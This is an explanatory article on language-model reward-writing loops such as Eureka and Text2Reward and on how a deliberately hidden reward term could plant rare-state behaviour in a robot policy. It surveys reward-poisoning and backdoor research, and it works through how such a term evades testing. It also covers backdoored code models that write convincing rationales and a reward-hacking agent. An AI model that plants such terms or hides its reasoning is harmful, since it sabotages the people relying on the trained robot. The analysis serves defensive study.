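# Hidden Reward Terms in Language-Model Reward-Writing Loops: Eureka, Text2Reward and Their Successors

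## How does a language model write and refine reward code?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a piece of code called the reward function gives the result a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to increase the total score it collects over time. The score might increase as a robot hand turns a cube closer to the target orientation, or as a running robot speeds up. Good reward functions are hard to write, and people have mostly written them by hand.

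In a reward-writing loop, a language model writes reward code, a learning algorithm trains a controller on it, and the model rewrites the code after receiving a report of how training went. Eureka and Text2Reward, both from 2023, set this pattern, and later systems use variations of it.

Letting a language model write the reward code creates a security problem. The learning algorithm optimizes only the reward, so anyone who can slip an extra term into the code can change what the robot learns to do. A hidden reward term is one added deliberately, without the users' knowledge, to reward behaviour the task does not call for. It would be hardest to notice if it took effect only in a few unusual states, because the robot would behave normally in all the others.

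### States, actions and rewards

At each time step of a reinforcement learning problem, the controller receives a description of the state (joint angles, object positions, velocities), chooses an action (usually a set of motor commands) and gets a reward. The policy is the rule that maps the controller's observations to its actions, and in modern robotics it is nearly always a neural network. In one of Eureka's benchmark tasks, a simulated Shadow Hand, a five-fingered robot hand, turns an object to a target orientation. The policy for that task takes 211 numbers as input and outputs 20.

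Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, a recent successor to Eureka, write the learner's goal in the standard way:

$$\pi_R = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function, and $\pi_R$ is the policy that collects the most reward on average. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Text2Reward's experiments used values of $\gamma$ from 0.85 to 0.99, depending on the simulator and the learning algorithm. A reward 20 steps away keeps 82% of its value at 0.99 but only 4% at 0.85, so the same distant bonus can influence a policy in one set-up and have almost no effect in another.

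Trial and error on a real robot is slow and breaks things, so most training happens in a simulator, a program that computes the physics. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company simulated thousands of humanoids in parallel and collected years of walking data in a few hours. Figure varied the terrain and the robots' physical parameters during training so that the resulting policy would work on a real robot, then moved it to its Figure 02 robot without further tuning.

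Rewards can be sparse or shaped. A sparse reward is given only when the task is done, such as 1 once a drawer is open and 0 until then. A shaped reward also credits progress, such as bringing the gripper near the handle and then grasping it. Sparse rewards are easy to write but often useless for learning, because a policy that starts with random actions may never complete the task and so never receive the reward. When Chang and colleagues trained a simulated Allegro hand to turn an object, it scored 0.06 on the task's own measure with the sparse reward and 11.37 with the shaped reward that came with the benchmark.

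Most of the labour goes into shaping the reward. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey by Serena Booth and others in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the resulting rewards were sub-optimal.

### What counts as a good reward function

The best reward function can't simply be the one that yields the most reward, since a function could pay a million points for standing still. Ma and colleagues take their definition from earlier work by Singh and others. Let $M$ be the environment: its states, its actions, and the rules by which one state follows another. Let $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ be the policy that a learning algorithm produces when it trains in $M$ on the reward function $R$. Let $F$ be a separate measure of how well a policy does the task, the fitness score. The reward design problem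 is then to find

$$\max_{R}\ F\big(\mathcal{A}_M(R)\big)$$

In Eureka, $R$ is a program, and the language model writes it from a sentence describing the task.

That line contains two levels of optimisation. The learning algorithm fits the policy to $R$ without access to $F$, while the outer loop compares reward functions by $F$, regardless of their code. The policy that training reaches, $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$, may fall well short of the ideal $\pi_R$. The same reward function can do well or badly depending on the algorithm and its settings, which is one reason nobody can judge a reward function just by reading it.

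The fitness score is often crude. For a robot arm opening a cabinet, it is 1 if the cabinet has opened past a fixed mark and 0 otherwise, however roughly the arm treated the cabinet. For the running humanoid, it is the distance gained. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that Eureka cannot itself define good performance, so a person has to supply the score.

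### A round of Eureka

Each run begins with a prompt containing general advice on writing rewards, a short description of the task, and source code for the simulated environment. The language model can work out from the source code which variables exist and what they mean, so nobody has to write a template for each new task. Eureka leaves out any existing reward code. A script then cuts the rest down to the part that computes the observations, partly to save money and partly because the models of 2023 could take in only a limited amount of text. The prompt also includes the code's comments, which for a version of the humanoid task in the MuJoCo simulator contained a long block explaining the layout of 376 observation values.

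The model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, then writes 16 candidates, each a complete reward function in Python. First drafts often crash, so drawing many at once makes it likely that at least one will run. Even if half of all drafts failed to run, all 16 would fail in only about one round in 65,000. In practice, every environment had at least one working candidate in the first round.

Eureka then trains a separate policy with each candidate that runs. It uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm in robotics) with the settings that the benchmark's makers had tuned for their own hand-written rewards. It computes each policy's fitness score and keeps the candidate whose policy scored highest.

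Eureka sends that candidate's code back to the language model with a training summary, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. To make the summary possible, the prompt requires each reward function to return the total reward and a dictionary of its named components. While the policy trains, Eureka records the value of each listed component at regular intervals. The summary gives those values as a row of numbers, with their maximum, mean and minimum, and the same figures for task success and episode length. Eureka also gives the model some rules of thumb. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole function. It should rescale, rewrite or drop a component that hardly changes during training, and scale down one that is much larger than the others.

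The Shadow Hand task shows how this works out. The first round's best candidate paid only for alignment between the object and its target orientation. Its summary showed the alignment component climbing from 0.03 to about 0.34 and staying there, while the success count rose to 9.29. In its reply the model called the component mostly adequate, remarked that episode lengths varied a good deal, and proposed a penalty for fast spinning. The second round's code, condensed here and with shorter names, looked like this:

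```python
def reward(obj_rot, goal_rot, obj_spin):
    # 0 when the object matches the goal, 1 when it is furthest off
    error = abs(dot(obj_rot, goal_rot) - 1) / 2
    alignment = exp(-20 * error)

    # charge for spinning faster than the limit
    excess = norm(obj_spin) - 5.0
    spin_penalty = where(excess > 0, exp(-10 * excess), 0)

    total = alignment - spin_penalty
    parts = {"alignment": alignment, "spin_penalty": spin_penalty}
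    return total, parts
```

The penalty has a bug that makes it shrink as the object spins faster. The exponential is close to 1 just above the speed limit, but half a unit over the limit the penalty is already below 0.01, so the policy is barely penalized when the object spins wildly. Nobody introduced the bug deliberately, and the score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Eureka measured the outcome and logged the named values, but no step in the loop checked whether the formula matched its label.

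The reward function returns the total reward and the dictionary of components as separate outputs. The learning algorithm trains on the total, while the summary reports the dictionary. The components need not sum to the total, even in code that hides nothing. For example, one Shadow Hand reward that Ma and colleagues print multiplies two components together and subtracts a third. Later instructions can be stricter. The prompt that *RDA* (2026) uses for its Eureka baseline requires components scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a total that is their weighted sum.

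The running humanoid is a second example of the rules of thumb in use. One component, meant to keep the robot upright, stayed between 3.0 and 3.3 throughout training, while the speed component rose from 1 to over 200. The model's reply identified the upright term as having little effect. It rescaled both terms and added a penalty for energy use, and the fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

Eureka repeats this cycle for five rounds. The prompt for each new round contains only the original instructions, the best candidate from the previous round, and that candidate's summary. At the end, Eureka returns the best candidate from any round. Chang and colleagues object to using only the previous round, because a bad round then becomes the starting point for the next one even when an earlier round produced better code. Their system keeps the five best reward functions and builds new ones from them.

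Ma and colleagues ran the search five times per task, each time from scratch. Each search produced 80 candidate reward functions, for a total of 400 per task, and took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. They ran training once for each intermediate candidate and five times for the final reward function.

People can step in at two points. A human-written reward function can replace the first round's output, and the model then improves on it. On a two-handed pouring task, the human-written version had a success rate of 0.11, and the best rewrite after a single round reached 0.91. A person can also type comments in place of the automatic summary. With typed comments, the humanoid ran slightly slower but with a steadier gait, and most of the 20 students who compared videos preferred this version.

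### What Eureka achieved

In 2023, Eureka's reward functions outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot. The average improvement was 52%, on a scale where the sparse reward scores 0 and the expert reward scores 1. With staged training, Eureka also taught a simulated Shadow Hand to spin a pen repeatedly, which had not been done with hand-written rewards.

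The claim that Eureka beat the experts on 83% of tasks is slightly generous, because it counts tasks on which Eureka only matched them. By the paper's own breakdown, the figure is 24 of 29 tasks, made up of all nine from one benchmark and 15 of 20 from the other. The comparison also sets the best result of a large search against a single expert function. But the training settings favoured the experts, since the benchmark's makers had tuned them for the expert rewards. When Chang and colleagues reran Eureka in 2026 with a different language model, Qwen3-Max, it beat the expert reward on four of six tasks, fell just short on a fifth, and clearly lost on the Shadow Hand (4.93 against 6.94). The overall result therefore seems to hold, though luck seems to play a large part in any single task.

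Eureka's reward functions often look nothing like expert ones. Ma and colleagues measured how closely the two kinds of reward moved together during training and found mostly weak correlations, which were weaker still on harder tasks. On the cabinet task, one Eureka reward had a correlation of −0.30 with the expert's, meaning that it tended to go down when the expert's went up. It still produced about twelve times the expert reward's gain over the sparse baseline. Someone reviewing generated reward code for security therefore can't treat an odd-looking term as a sign of tampering, because odd terms are common and some of them are the reason the code works.

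### Text2Reward

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses a loop that involves more people. An expert writes a compact description of the environment in the style of Python classes, and the language model gets this instead of raw source code. The description lists attributes, such as a cube's position and velocity or a robot's gripper and joints, and gives each one a type and a short comment. The prompt also lists helper functions, such as ones for working with rotations and for checking whether the gripper is holding an object.

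The prompt recommends staged rewards in nested if-else statements, and the generated code often has this structure. In one reward function for lifting a cube, the reward for height applies only once the gripper holds the cube. This is a state-conditioned bonus, a reward term that applies only when the system is in certain states. Because such terms are common and useful in reward code, a malicious one is hard to identify by its form.

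Text2Reward can add a worked example to the prompt, drawn from a library of task instructions paired with reward code. Experts write the first entries, and the library can then grow with code that the language model generates. For each new task, a text-embedding model (which turns sentences into lists of numbers, so that similar sentences get similar lists) finds the stored instruction closest to the new one, and that instruction and its code go into the prompt. Xie and colleagues retrieved only one example at a time ($k=1$) because of limits on prompt length, and they removed the expert solution to the task at hand. Experts wrote the library examples used in the reported benchmark tests.

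A single example in the prompt can strongly influence the reward code a model writes. The expert reward for moving a cube to a goal position gives 5 points for success and 1 for a secure grasp, while the expert reward for lifting a cube gives 2.25 and 0.25. In the code the model wrote with an example in its prompt, these values are swapped, with 5 and 1 for lifting and 2.25 and 0.25 for moving. The retriever had almost certainly supplied each task as the example for the other, and the model copied the numbers. Xie and colleagues found that examples usually helped, but on a door-opening task the code written with an example omitted the term for the door's movement, and learning suffered.

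Before training starts, Text2Reward runs the reward code. If it crashes, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again until the code runs. This repair step cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero.

Text2Reward has no automatic fitness score inside its loop. After a policy trains, the user sees videos of it and a learning curve, but no code, and writes a comment in everyday language. The next prompt combines the previous code, a description of what happened, and the comment. In one case, the instruction was to make a four-legged robot called the Ant lie down. The robot lay down the wrong way up, the user said which way its body should face, and the next reward function fixed the problem. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments could raise the success rate from zero to nearly 100%, but the improvement was much smaller when the first draft of the reward code was poor.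 The researchers acted as the user in these tests, so the results are weak evidence of how well a newcomer's comments would work.

Text2Reward's reward functions matched or beat the experts' on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. The method also taught two simulated robots six movements for which no expert reward existed, including a backflip. The authors judged success from videos and reported rates between 94% and 100%. Two of the manipulation policies, one for picking up a cube and one for stacking a cube on another, also ran on a real Franka robot arm.

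### Reward-writing loops in 2026

The original Eureka code was last updated in May 2024, according to eureka-research, the project's GitHub page, but the method has become a standard tool. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) credits Eureka with establishing the basic loop. *RDA* reran Eureka with GPT-5, and *RF-Agent* (2026) reran it with GPT-4o. *Text2Touch* (2025) reused its prompts for touch-based manipulation, and *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) presented it as a method for managing radio networks.

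Coding agents have also built rewards for use outside simulation. In *ENPIRE* (2026), an agent used a few minutes of recorded successes and failures to build a camera-based reward that detects whether a zip tie is fastened. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes RoboCoach, whose agent revises other training code as well as the reward, which gives a reviewer more code to check. RoboCoach's policies succeeded 68% of the time on average across four real-robot tasks, compared with 51% for reference policies with matched budgets.

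### What has been shown about attacks

Poisoning is tampering with the data, code or feedback used in training or generation so as to change the result. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model or policy that appears only when a trigger is present. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction, although its user did not write it.

In theory, an attacker could tamper with a reward-writing loop by altering the task text or environment code in the prompt, planting an entry in the example library, supplying a compromised language model, or falsifying the training summary. Searches of the research literature and the web on 6 December 2026 found no published test of these or any other attacks on such a loop, in simulation or on a real robot.

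The closest case to a hidden reward term is an attack that uses such a loop, described in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). One language model writes reward functions for an adversary, an agent meant to make a victim's policy fail. A second model evaluates the results, and the best reward function goes back into the prompt for another round. The structure closely resembles Eureka's, and it suggests that language models can write rewards for harmful ends when the operator wants them to. A hidden term is a different problem because the operator does not want it.

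The evidence therefore has to come from other kinds of system. It is strongest for the last step, from corrupted training to a misbehaving policy. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors by poisoning the reward signal in simple control problems and MuJoCo robot simulations. That is close to what a hidden reward term would do, though their attack altered the reward values directly and involved no language model. *Fox in the Henhouse* reports a backdoor that needed no access to the victim's rewards. The attacker supplied a third-party policy for the victim to train with, corrupted 3% of the training data through ordinary interaction, and reached a peak success rate above 90%. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) report the first reinforcement learning backdoor to carry over to real robot hardware. Their attack tampered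 with the simulator and left the rewards unchanged.

The closest work on poisoned prompts and examples concerns robot control code. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes an attack in which corrupted examples in the prompt lead a language model to write robot programs with a hidden defect that activates when a particular sight appears in front of the robot's camera. Such a program acts on the robot directly, whereas a reward function affects it only through training, so the robot may or may not learn the planted behaviour.

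Evidence about compromised models comes from general programming. *AKRASIA* (2026) presents backdoors for code-writing models that reason step by step before they answer. In one variant, the model writes a convincing rationale for the tampered output, so reading a model's explanation of its code may not reveal a hidden term.

False training summaries most closely resemble false feedback in prompt optimisation, where a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on how each version scored. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) found that such loops were fairly robust to tampered queries but much more vulnerable to tampered feedback, especially fake scores that looked genuine. The experiments covered general-purpose assistants, where a bad rewrite takes effect immediately. In Eureka, a reward function rewritten in response to false feedback would be selected only if the policy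 trained with it achieved the highest fitness score.

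## What is a hidden reward term, and when does it change what the controller learns?

A hidden reward term is one that someone adds deliberately, that its users don't know about, and that rewards something the task doesn't call for. The same line of code would be a mistake if it were unintentional, or a design choice open to debate if users knew about it, like a bonus for saving energy that somewhat reduces speed. A planted term can meet all three conditions and still have no effect on the trained policy, because the bonus is too small or because the policy never triggers it during training.

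A reviewer who has only the code can work out what behavior a term rewards and what a policy trained on it would probably do, but not why the term was written or whether anyone tried to conceal it. The same mathematics applies whoever wrote the term, and whether they were malicious or careless.

### Shaping, honest errors and reward hacking

Benign reward code often contains thresholds, stages and one-off bonuses. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, found that the reward functions their language model wrote commonly combined one-time bonuses for events with small rewards for progress. Their system gives each reward function a dictionary that persists across steps within an episode, so the code can give a bonus once and record that it has done so. An attacker who wanted to give a bonus only once per episode would use the same dictionary.

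The paper also describes honest errors in detail. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote rewards for nine grid-world tasks and four MuJoCo tasks, and the researchers trained policies on them with PPO. In DoorKey-8×8, an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect this reward, and it solved the task only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. Other functions contained mistakes about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. In a later test whose prompt documented every action and data field, the researchers found no invalid actions or undocumented fields in the final code. A rarer failure was a bonus too small to guide learning.

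Mistakes like these are easy to notice because they ruin the task, and a hidden term that did as much damage would also show up in the success rate. Across ten DoorKey-8×8 runs, each with its own reward function, success averaged 58.3% with a standard deviation of 47.3 percentage points, so most functions must have either worked well or failed almost completely. When the researchers trained five reward functions with five random seeds each, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success (95% interval 66% to 100%).

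Unintentional errors can also escape notice. Eureka's Shadow Hand penalty, which shrank as the object spun faster, went unnoticed while the fitness score rose, so a good score doesn't rule out a faulty term.

The circling agent was reward hacking, which means that it collected reward in a way the designer did not intend. Reward hacking requires a flawed reward and a learning algorithm good enough to find the flaw. With a hidden term, the policy does what the term's author intended, and only the users are surprised. The two can look identical from outside. If a robot arm drops glassware at one end of the bench, someone could have set a threshold carelessly or planted it deliberately.

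### Which added terms are harmless

Adding a bonus meant to speed up learning can change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows this with a bicycle a few moves away from its goal. Each move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. A designer then adds 3 for each move towards the goal, so a move forward earns 2 and a move back still earns −1. Going one step forward and one step back therefore earns 1, and a rider who repeats this long enough collects more than the reward for reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 paper by Randløv and Alstrøm that reports a similar result from an experiment, in which the agent rode in circles around its starting point because it was rewarded for riding towards the goal and not penalized for riding away.

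The cure is to charge for leaving a good state what the bonus paid for entering it. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the following term to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the bicycle example, $\gamma$ is 1. If the potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, a move back now reduces the reward by an extra 3. The forward-and-back loop loses 2 in total, as it did without the bonus.

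Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a term of this form never changes the optimal policy. The added payments cancel along any path:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the last state's term goes to zero as the episode length goes to infinity. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy that starts in $s_0$.

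The proof Klassen presents establishes the same result for a single decision. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the most reward a controller can expect to collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The added term changes this value to $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Because $\Phi(s)$ depends on the state but not on the action, the ranking of actions stays the same. The same subtraction applies to the value of any policy, so a policy that was close to optimal stays just as close.

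When episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, the shaping terms don't fully cancel, because $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes from 2025, removes this term by subtracting the final state's potential at the last step. Code that omits the subtraction rewards the policy for finishing in a high-potential state, even though each line looks like proper shaping. The theorem also concerns the optimal policy, which training may not find. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration. An attacker could use such a potential to sabotage training, but not to make a chosen bad action optimal.

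Ng and colleagues also proved that any change outside the safe form, except multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. According to *Reward Shaping*, the proof assumes that the environment's dynamics are unrestricted, and Jenner and others later reached a similar result from weaker assumptions. But a particular robot in a particular simulator is a single fixed environment, so a term outside the safe form may or may not change the best policy there.

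Most benign reward code is outside the safe form. Wang and colleagues note that their generated rewards are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Even a one-time bonus can change which path a policy prefers, and a bonus paid at every step can make prolonging an episode more rewarding than finishing the task. A test based on the theorem can therefore confirm that a term is safe but can't identify a malicious one.

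### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A robot picks parts from a bin and earns 100 points per episode on average, with a standard deviation of 2. In 1 of every 1,000 episodes, a part gets wedged against the wall of the bin. The robot can work the part loose (the good action) or drag it out along the wall (the bad action). The good action is worth 5 points more than the bad one, counting all points from then until the end of the episode. An attacker adds a bonus $B$ that the robot receives once, and only for dragging a wedged part.

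If $B$ is 4, the good action still leads by 1 point and the best policy doesn't change. If $B$ is 6, the bad action leads by 1 point, and a policy that learns to maximise its reward switches to it. It behaves as before in the other 999 episodes. The average return on the real task falls by

$$0.001 \times 5 = 0.005$$

from 100 to 99.995. An average over $n$ episodes has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{n}$, so a tester who wants the drop to equal two standard errors needs

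$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 2}{0.005}\right)^2 = 640{,}000$$

ordinary episodes. Even that assumes the tester knows the honest average exactly. If they have to estimate it from a clean policy, they need 1.28 million episodes of each. The requirement also grows with the square of the rarity, so a state that occurs in 1 of 10,000 episodes pushes the first figure up to 64 million. A test of 100 episodes would have only about a 10% chance of including a wedged part at all, whereas a test that started with one would show the 5-point gap almost immediately.

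The problem isn't visible in the training reward either. The reward rises slightly, by 0.001 points per episode, because the policy loses 5 points and gains 6 each time.

The attacker could not have achieved this with a potential, because giving the wedged state a high $\Phi$ would shift the value of both actions equally and leave the gap at 5. The hidden term works because it rewards only one of the two actions and never subtracts that reward later.

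Because of discounting, the bonus must be larger if it arrives late. If it arrives 20 steps after the action that earns it, the attacker needs a bonus above 6.1 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, but above 129 when $\gamma$ is 0.85.

### Where the attack breaks down

Suppose the robot can push the part back against the wall and collect the bonus again. Seventeen rounds yield 102 points, more than an ordinary episode does, so if the episode is long enough, the highest-scoring policy abandons the task and keeps wedging the part against the wall. This is reward flooding again, and it is visible in the success rate.

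Paying only once per episode doesn't fully solve the attacker's problem, because the policy may learn to create the wedged state on purpose. Say that doing so costs $c$ points of task reward. Wedging a part and then dragging it out changes the policy's total by $B - 5 - c$. The attack stays rare only if

$$5 < B < 5 + c$$

With $B = 6$ and $c = 0.5$, the detour earns half a point, so the policy makes it in every episode. The task return then drops by 5.5 points instead of 0.005, which a handful of test episodes would reveal. The attacker can avoid the upper limit by choosing a state that the robot can't bring about, such as the colour of an object that someone else puts in the bin. Otherwise, they have to estimate both the value gap and how much return the detour itself loses, and an attacker who can only insert a line of code may be unable to measure either.

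A state that never occurs in training is useless to the attacker. The policy never collects the bonus, so the term has no effect on what the policy later does in that state. A very rare state is only slightly more useful. Wang and colleagues trained their grid-world policies for 3,000 episodes. A state that occurs once in 1,000 episodes would appear about three times in such a run, and the policy would have to try the bad action on one of those occasions to learn that it is rewarded. In a million episodes, the state would appear about 1,000 times.

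Rarity therefore makes the behaviour harder for testers to find, but also harder for the policy to learn. The figure of 640,000 episodes is based on the generous assumption that the policy has learned the bad action perfectly.

### Experiments with natural triggers

None of the experiments on poisoned rewards used a reward-writing loop, but several show what a reward change can make a policy learn. One of the oldest, from Ashcraft and Karra's *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021), is the closest to a hidden reward term. The agent had to reach a goal in a small grid world without stepping in lava, which formed a river with a gap in it. In some layouts, three extra lava squares joined the river to make a cross or a T. When the agent could see that shape, the reward function gave a reward only for stepping into one of the shape's squares. Otherwise,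 the agent received the normal reward.

After 40 million frames of training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the shape, but went to the lava in 94 of 100 with the shape in view. This trigger could occur naturally in that world, and the researchers did not alter the agent's observations to create it. A few lines of reward code could have specified the whole change.

Ashcraft and Karra had one advantage over someone who controls only the code, because they also chose how often the trigger appeared. They report that the balance between clean and triggered data was often critical, and that training often succeeded with 10% to 20% triggered data, which is 100 to 200 times the rate in the bin example.

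They also retrained one member of a team of four pursuers that had to surround a moving target. The new reward function rewarded the pursuer for being one step short of surrounding the target and penalised it for finishing. After about 1.2 million frames, the pursuer frequently stopped one step short, so a small reward for not quite finishing can be enough for this kind of sabotage.

Zhang and colleagues used two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D. Their attacker starts with a normally trained policy and specifies a version that acts the same except in trigger states, where it moves the robot's joints to make it fall over. An optimiser then searches for the smallest changes to the recorded rewards that would make this version the best policy. The setting $\epsilon$ is the margin by which the attacker's chosen action must beat every alternative. The triggers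 were head angles that normal policies rarely reach, between 3 and 4 degrees for Hopper and more than 34 degrees backwards for Walker2D. At test time, the researchers wrote the trigger angle into the robot's observations at a chosen moment. They repeated each experiment five times.

The percentages below give the loss of return compared with a normally trained policy.

| $\epsilon$ | Hopper, no trigger | Hopper, trigger | Walker2D, no trigger | Walker2D, trigger |
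|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.64% | 72.08% | 9.02% | 63.78% |
| 0.1 | 23.42% | 68.35% | 3.78% | 60.97% |
| 0.25 | 6.72% | 85.01% | 4.59% | 71.27% |
| 0.5 | 2.18% | 82.31% | 25.57% | 84.87% |
| 2.0 | 6.14% | 85.57% | 20.56% | 83.76% |
| 4.0 | 19.36% | 78.50% | 23.91% | 89.16% |

The paper's headline figures are losses of 2.18% and 4.59% without the trigger, and of up to 82.31% and 71.27% with it, using a setting of 0.5 for Hopper and 0.25 for Walker2D. The backdoor worked at every setting, but in half of the twelve cases the policy also lost more than 19% of its normal return. The best setting for Hopper was the worst for Walker2D, so an attacker who can't experiment could easily pick a bad one.

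A 2% loss would be hard to spot, since the standard deviation between seeds was 23% of the mean in the Hopper runs that Wang and colleagues did without any added reward, although their training set-up was different. But 2% is about 400 times the loss in the bin example. In real training, the damage extends beyond the trigger state, partly because this attack spreads its changes over many ordinary states and probably also because a neural network uses the same weights for every state.

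A smaller comparison in the same paper is more relevant to reward code. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the trigger was the cart being more than 0.5 to the right of centre. Zhang and colleagues tested their optimised attack against cruder ones, including a fixed penalty for any action other than the attacker's choice in trigger states. The fixed penalty worked just as well. Its poisoned policy scored 497 out of 500 without the trigger and 9 with it, compared with 497 and 8 for the optimised attack. One if-statement in a reward function could apply that penalty. The optimised attack was harder to spot because its changes in trigger states were smaller, at 1.64 on the researchers' measure against 4.0 for the fixed penalty.

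CartPole is one of the simplest control problems, and the figures need some caution. In the paper's main CartPole tests, the optimised attack did far worse, with triggered scores between 136 and 442 depending on $\epsilon$.

### Why fixed bonuses fail on harder tasks

Much of the early work on backdoors in reinforcement learning used a fixed reward of $+c$ for the attacker's chosen action and $-c$ for any other. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, proved that this can't work in every environment, however large $c$ is. In both of their small counterexamples, it fails because the agent can collect a bonus more than once.

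In one case, the chosen action earns $c$ and no further reward follows. If the agent refuses, it loses $c$ but survives and can collect $c$ repeatedly in later trigger states. At the discount factors common in robotics, refusing is worth more. Raising $c$ doesn't help, because it multiplies the value of both options by the same factor.

The other counterexample has a short path and a long path to the finish. The trigger appears at random along the way, so the long path offers more chances to collect the hidden reward, and the agent learns to take it. Here the attack does change behaviour at the trigger, but it also makes the agent visibly slow. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the long path becomes better once the trigger appears in more than 1% of steps, so a rare trigger would avoid the slowdown.

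The SleeperNets attack avoids both difficulties by calculating a separate reward for each triggered step. After the episode ends, it estimates from the record how much reward came after the trigger. It then subtracts that amount, so that only the attacker's bonus affects the choice, and adjusts the previous step's reward so that ordinary states keep their value. In six environments, including highway merging, Atari games and Bitcoin trading, the agents took the attacker's action 100% of the time when they saw the trigger and kept at least 96.5% of a clean agent's return.

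Rathbun and colleagues ran a fixed-reward attack called TrojDRL on the same tasks. Its success rate was 99.8% on the game Breakout but 57.2% on highway merging. In a car-racing game it was 73.0%, and the agent kept 26.6% of its normal return. These results are a better guide to what a line of reward code might do than the perfect score, because a reward function runs at each step and has no information about how the episode will end.

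In the SleeperNets experiments, triggers appeared in between 0.005% and 0.5% of steps. If episodes in the bin example last 200 steps and the wedged state takes up one step when it occurs, it makes up 0.0005% of all steps, a tenth of the lowest SleeperNets rate. The attack reached 0.0006% in the trading task, but it did so by using the trigger less whenever the agent had already learned the backdoor. A simulation with a billion steps would still contain the wedged state 5,000 times, which might be enough to affect what the controller learns. None of these experiments tested a fixed bonus on a natural state that rare.

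### How large the bonus has to be

Many training programs clip or rescale rewards, and a reward far outside the usual range is easy to detect. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) therefore asked what an attacker can do if every altered reward must stay within the environment's original range. In their simplest example, one action ends the episode with no reward, and the other leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the second action is worth 99, so a bonus capped at 1 cannot make the first action preferable.

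This limit made the earlier attacks much less successful on most tasks. SleeperNets still succeeded 100% of the time on the game Breakout, but its success rate was 55.6% on Q\*bert, 11.3% on Pacman and zero on Frogger. Breakout is probably easy to attack because a single wrong move rarely matters.

The new attack, Q-Incept, makes up for the weaker rewards by falsifying the agent's history. It finds moments when the agent's action turned out well and changes the record to show that the agent saw the trigger and took the attacker's action. The agent then learns that the attacker's action leads to good results. Q-Incept's success rate reached 100% in five of seven environments, 93.21% in a network-defence task called CAGE-2 and 61.60% in highway merging. When Rathbun and colleagues left out the falsified actions, success on CAGE-2 stayed below 5%, so changing rewards within normal limits was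 far from enough, at least on that task.

How far this restricts a hidden term depends on the loop. A Eureka reward function has no natural range, since the language model writes a new function each round. One humanoid's speed component passed 200, so a large bonus would not look out of place there. *RDA*'s prompt for its Eureka baseline asks for components between 0 and 1. Within that range, a hidden term could still change a close decision, but it would be unlikely to make a robot do something that ends the episode early and forfeits all later reward.

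However, an action can cause real harm without losing any reward. If the reward function doesn't measure how close the arm passes to a person, the policy loses no reward by passing dangerously close. The gap between the good and the bad action, which was 5 in the bin example, is then close to zero. A tiny bonus is enough to make the policy choose the bad action, and no number of ordinary test episodes will show a fall in return. The easiest behaviours to plant are those that neither the reward nor the fitness score measures.

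### What control of the code does not give

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues point out that earlier backdoor attacks required the attacker to read the agent's rewards as well as change them, and that the more recent of these attacks often required malware with direct access to the training machine's memory. The table compares what the attackers in these experiments could do during training.

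| Attacker | Adjusts rewards as training proceeds | Changes recorded observations | Changes recorded actions | Sets how often the trigger appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashcraft and Karra, lava test | No | No | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, optimised attack | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rathbun and colleagues, SleeperNets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rathbun and colleagues, Q-Incept | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
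| Someone who controls only reward code | No | No | No | No |

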